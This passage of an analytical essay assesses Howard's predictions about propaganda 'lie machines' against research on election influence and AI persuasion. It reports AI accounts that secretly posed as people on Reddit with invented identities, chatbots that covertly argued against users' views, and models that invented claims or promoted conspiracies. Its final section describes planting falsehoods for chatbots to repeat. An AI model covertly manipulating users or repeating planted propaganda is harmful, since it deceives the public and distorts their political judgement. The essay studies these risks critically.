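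Ball also says that Howard's assumption about Vote Leave was "orders of magnitude" too high. That seems unfair, because Howard's two 10% rates multiply to 1%, which is not far from 0.7%. Howard's bigger mistake was applying the rate to 80 million people. Even if Vote Leave's extra advertising had reached all 25.6 million voters on Facebook and moved 0.7% of them, it would have switched about 179,000 votes, well short of the 634,751 needed. Voters may be easier to move in a referendum that divides both main parties than in an American election, but someone would have to show that the advertising moved enough of them to change the result.

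### The demand for lies

Huq faults Howard for neglecting the demand for lies, and thinks the best analysis suggests that Russian trolls did not change the 2016 result. The Twitter study provides some quantitative support for his criticism. If strong Republicans see most of the pro-Trump propaganda, a large audience may mean only that the propaganda reached people who like it.

Howard's argument depends on how many votes would have been different without the lie machine, and neither the number of readers nor the number of shares measures that. Suppose a million people read a false story about Clinton, and 990,000 of them already intended to vote for Trump. Only the other 10,000 could switch to him, so a 1% success rate among them would produce 100 votes, not the 10,000 we would get by counting 1% of all readers. Some of those 100 people might have switched anyway after reading a similar story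 elsewhere.

Propaganda can still do harm when its audience already wants it. A story can encourage existing supporters to vote, donate or harass someone, and the IRA also tried to persuade some of Clinton's likely supporters not to vote. Eady and colleagues partly tested for this by counting abstentions and third-party votes as well as switches to Trump, and again found no relationship with exposure.

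There is less evidence for Howard's separate claim about trust. People with more IRA posts in their feeds did not come to see the candidates as further apart, but that does not measure trust in elections. Eady and colleagues suggest that foreign campaigns may also succeed by provoking a reaction to the interference itself. Ball, who supported Remain, had a similar worry about Howard's evidence, because it gave angry Remain supporters reason to believe that someone had stolen the referendum from them. Exaggerating a lie machine's power can damage trust in a result even if the lies changed few votes.

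### Changing the conversation

Propaganda may work by changing what people talk about, even if it does not change what they believe. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, tested this with Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that spreads invented stories. To hide a story's origin, the campaign first places it online, often on a website that imitates a news outlet, and then paid influencers spread it until ordinary users repeat it without knowing where it came from.

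The researchers, from Clemson University in South Carolina, studied eleven false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife, released between July 2023 and December 2024. The stories were easy to track because they used unusual words. For example, hardly anyone mentioned Zelensky and "Bugatti" together before Storm-1516 claimed that the couple had bought one. For each story, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the weeks after it.

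| Share of posts or searches about the Zelenskys | Before release | Change in first week | Change in second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points |
| Posts on X implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | No clear change |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points |

The second row matters most because a post containing "Bugatti" might be debunking the story. To measure accusations of corruption, the researchers used a language model to classify 40,000 posts. Its labels matched those of human coders on 73% of a test sample, which is enough to detect a large change but not to measure it precisely. The rise suggests that the stories added to the accusations against Zelensky rather than just replacing older ones. Fact-checks made up only 0.3% of the posts.

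The effect on accusations was large but brief. Averaged over the eighteen months, these eleven stories added about one accusation for every hundred posts about Zelensky. Warren and colleagues suggest that the whole campaign may have influenced 7 to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics, but this assumes that its other stories were as effective as these eleven. The design also assumes that nothing else caused the increases. If Storm-1516 released its stories when Ukrainian corruption was already about to become news, the study would overestimate their effect.

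The study does identify a gap in the earlier research. If a false story made everyone slightly more hostile to Zelensky, whether they saw the original post or heard about it from a friend, comparing people who saw the post with people who did not would show no effect, because both groups would have changed equally. The Twitter study could miss an indirect effect of this kind. But that does not prove that one exists, and the Clemson study did not measure anyone's beliefs or votes.

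Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that changing the conversation can influence policymakers who take it as a sign of what the public believes. Some politicians did pick up Storm-1516's stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to one that accused Zelensky of buying yachts, and used it to argue against funding Ukraine. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, then a senator, also repeated one of the campaign's fakes. Both already opposed American aid to Ukraine, so the stories gave them another argument against it. To show that Storm-1516 changed policy, researchers would need to find politicians who changed their position because of it.

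## Artificial intelligence in propaganda: Howard's predictions and the record since

Howard expects lie machines to become more convincing than those of 2016. According to Flores-Saviaga, he predicts that fake users will become as dynamic and interactive as our friends and family, and that sensors in household products will supply data for personalised propaganda. According to the *BIISS Journal* reviewer, Howard also expects foreign governments to use AI in influence operations, and thinks parties in democracies are bound to use it on each other and on voters sooner or later. Neither reviewer mentions a deadline, so these predictions are hard to prove wrong.

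### What "AI" meant in 2020

The publicity for *Lie Machines* on Howard's website calls the Twitter bots of the time "artificially intelligent". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Artificial intelligence can save democracy unless it destroys it first* uses the term just as broadly. Its examples include #MacronLeaks, a hashtag campaign to make the French politician Emmanuel Macron look like a fraud.

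Most of these bots were simple. A program can fill a hashtag with football scores without understanding anything or answering anyone. Campaigns also had machine learning, which finds patterns in data to predict, for example, which voters might be receptive. *Persuasion Pipeline*, a report by the American advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, contrasts software that only classifies or predicts with generative AI, which also creates advertisements and holds conversations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two and a half years after Howard's book. From then on, anyone could get a program to write an article or argue with a stranger at almost no cost.

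Howard predicted that parties in democracies would start using AI. Under the broad meaning, which counts Twitter bots as AI, they were already doing so when he wrote. The prediction is informative only if AI means software that can write and converse.

### Fake users who can argue

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of what the accounts wrote, counts more than 1,500 comments. The software inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and tailored its replies to match. Some accounts also used invented identities. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told users in late April.

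Fake users can now argue with strangers for months. The best evidence on whether they argue well comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The table compares each group's change in agreement with that of people who had a non-political chat.

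| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As part of their coaching, they could read what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate test, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

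The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This is slightly at odds with Howard's expectation that fake users will be convincing because they resemble people we know. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human than the fast one, but it persuaded them less. However, everyone was talking to a stranger, and the experiments did not test a fake friend who had spent months earning someone's trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Howard was right that fake users would become interactive and more convincing,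 but in the evidence so far their persuasiveness comes from the speed and volume of their arguments rather than from companionship.

Those arguments do not have to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models told to promote the theory substantially raised belief in it, and models told to debunk it lowered belief. The researchers found that debunking had no consistent advantage over promotion.

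More encouragingly, Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and that one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards help only if the operator cannot switch to a model that lacks them. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on what they wrote, whereas promoting the conspiracy had little effect. Howard's lie machines rely on citizens to pass lies on, and people whom an AI persuades in private may not do so.

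### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other was unmodified, but some of its users finished with one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

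The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and most people probably do not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

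A political party could not easily use the covert method, because it would need control of a chatbot that people already use. The company that runs the chatbot would have that control. If the company could move a tenth of the electorate by one point, the average shift across the whole electorate would be a tenth of a point. That could matter in an extremely close vote, but the experiment measured views on one policy, and people can change their view on a policy without changing their vote.

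Campaigns can start an open conversation by sending a text message, and some American ones did so before the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, who used AI chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, but only with people who reply. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli writes that one campaign reported responses from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

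Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1,700 reply. If each of them had a conversation as effective as the open one in the eight-week experiment, about 357 people would change their answer on one policy question. This estimate is optimistic because many people who reply will not stay for a proper discussion. Fewer still will change their vote.

The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore do better to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, when other campaigns are trying to get voters' attention too.

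The cost of reaching people limits how much money AI can save campaigns. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Howard attributes much of the novelty of lie machines to cheap production. Generative AI lowers production costs further, but campaigns still have to pay to get voters' attention.

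### Does personal data help?

According to the *BIISS Journal* reviewer, Howard describes apps that showed canvassers for Brexit and Donald Trump which homes were likely to be receptive, and supplied scripts to suit the residents' personalities. Experiments have mostly tested tailored messages rather than the choice of whom to approach, and the results are unimpressive.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion. All of them changed attitudes, but neither microtargeting nor a conversation with the AI was much more persuasive than one generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by contrast, found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. The two studies had similar results on the use of personal data. Simon reports that in the second experiment, which covered more than 42,000 people, tailoring answers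 to people's attitudes and demographics added little, while packing answers with facts made them more persuasive.

These results are indirect evidence against Howard's expectation that data from household devices will make propaganda more effective. The data would improve a message only if a campaign could learn something more useful from the records of a car or a fridge than from the voter's own stated opinions, which seems unlikely. The records might be more useful for choosing whom to contact and when, because a campaign that knows when someone is at home and unoccupied has a better chance of a reply. Persuasion experiments cannot show whether campaigns will buy such data, which is a question about the data trade.

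### Parties and foreign governments

Howard's predictions about who would use AI have been more accurate. The broadest evidence comes from *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment, of which he is president. It covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. The panel found 215 incidents involving generative AI, in 40 of the countries (80%). Nine in ten incidents involved creating content, such as images, videos, audio messages and social media posts.

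| Source of the incident | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 46% | 99 |
| Candidates and parties | 25% | 54 |
| Foreign actors | 20% | 43 |
| Others | 9% | 19 |

The table shows that parties and foreign actors both used AI in elections. It doesn't reliably show which used it more, because foreign operations have a strong reason to hide their origin and may account for many of the unknown cases.

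The headline figure of 80% has the same weakness as the Oxford programme's count of countries with troll armies, because one fake recording is enough to put a country on the list. IPIE also reports that 69% of the incidents "were described as having a harmful role", but these descriptions do not measure the effect on voters, which cannot be determined from a count of incidents.

Tadepalli reports that US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this and did badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI did not persuade voters, but election results cannot support that conclusion. Many other things influenced the vote, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. A campaign can also use AI just to make an ordinary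 advertisement more cheaply, and we should not expect that advertisement to work better than one made without AI.

Howard was right that parties would use AI on voters, but not all of this use fits his definition of a lie machine. Parsi told CBS News that the chatbots were another way to make people feel "seen and listened to", and a chatbot that uses a candidate's programme to answer questions truthfully does not meet the definition. The Oxford Internet Institute post proposes another honest use, in which bots intervene when people share known misinformation. Neither the *BIISS Journal* reviewer nor Flores-Saviaga mentions honest uses when describing Howard's predictions.

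The clearest case of foreign use is DCWeekly, a propaganda website with ties to Russia. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what changed when its operators adopted generative AI. They examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the switch, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site doubled its output, and its articles remained as persuasive as before.

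This fits Howard's account of lie machines well, because the operators used AI to produce more material at the same quality. But the evidence comes from one website, and a comparison over time cannot easily separate the effect of the software from any other changes the operators made, such as to their budget. Doubling the number of articles also does not mean that readership doubled.

Tadepalli calls AI-driven foreign operations "hilariously ineffective". His main evidence is OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and the clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. Some Russian campaigns reach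 real audiences. Storm-1516, for example, briefly but measurably increased accusations of corruption against Zelensky. Foreign governments have adopted AI as Howard predicted, but its effect on their output is better documented than its effect on anyone's beliefs.

### Were the fears overstated?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections, and that in 2024 AI mattered much less than older problems, such as politicians' willingness to lie. They expect this to continue because mass persuasion is hard with any tool, audiences are difficult to reach, microtargeting adds little, voters' loyalties and circumstances matter more than AI content, and people are selective about whom they trust.

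Their argument about reach has held up best. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had almost no effect, and few voters answered a campaign's chatbot. Their scepticism about microtargeting has also held up.

Their claim about persuasion needs more revision. They cite field experiments in which campaign advertising and canvassing had almost no effect on how people voted. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Simon now accepts that AI persuasion is real, and says he would have been sceptical of such results five years ago. He argues that getting someone's attention is the harder problem.

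Partisan loyalty does not protect voters completely either. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute conversation moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and affected even strong partisans. But a Trump supporter whose rating of Kamala Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump, so Simon and Altay can accept this result and still maintain that loyalties decide most votes.

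The IPIE's findings do not refute Simon and Altay, because AI can be used in 40 countries' elections without deciding any of them. But Simon and Altay did not directly measure AI's effect on the 2024 results either. They infer from earlier research on campaigns that the effect was small, and that inference becomes less secure as people start to use AI in ways that earlier campaigns could not exploit.

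### Falsehoods planted for chatbots

One such use is asking a chatbot for the news. A propagandist can publish false stories in the hope that chatbots will find and repeat them. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. The audit tested known falsehoods, so this does not mean that a third of the chatbots' ordinary answers contain Russian propaganda. Chatbots have also changed a great deal since then.

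An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that the propaganda AI absorbs and repeats is a greater threat than the propaganda it creates. The argument is worth taking seriously because a campaign that texts voters has to interrupt them, while someone who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention and wants an answer. The propagandist also does not need a fake user, personal data or even a social media account.

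The reviewers do not mention this method in their accounts of Howard's predictions, which concern AI that propagandists operate themselves. It still fits the concept of a lie machine, with a chatbot distributing the false stories instead of a social media feed. The AI company spreads them unwittingly, much like citizens who share false stories by mistake. Howard's proposal for regular public audits would help, but auditors would have to test a chatbot's answers as well as the algorithms that rank posts.
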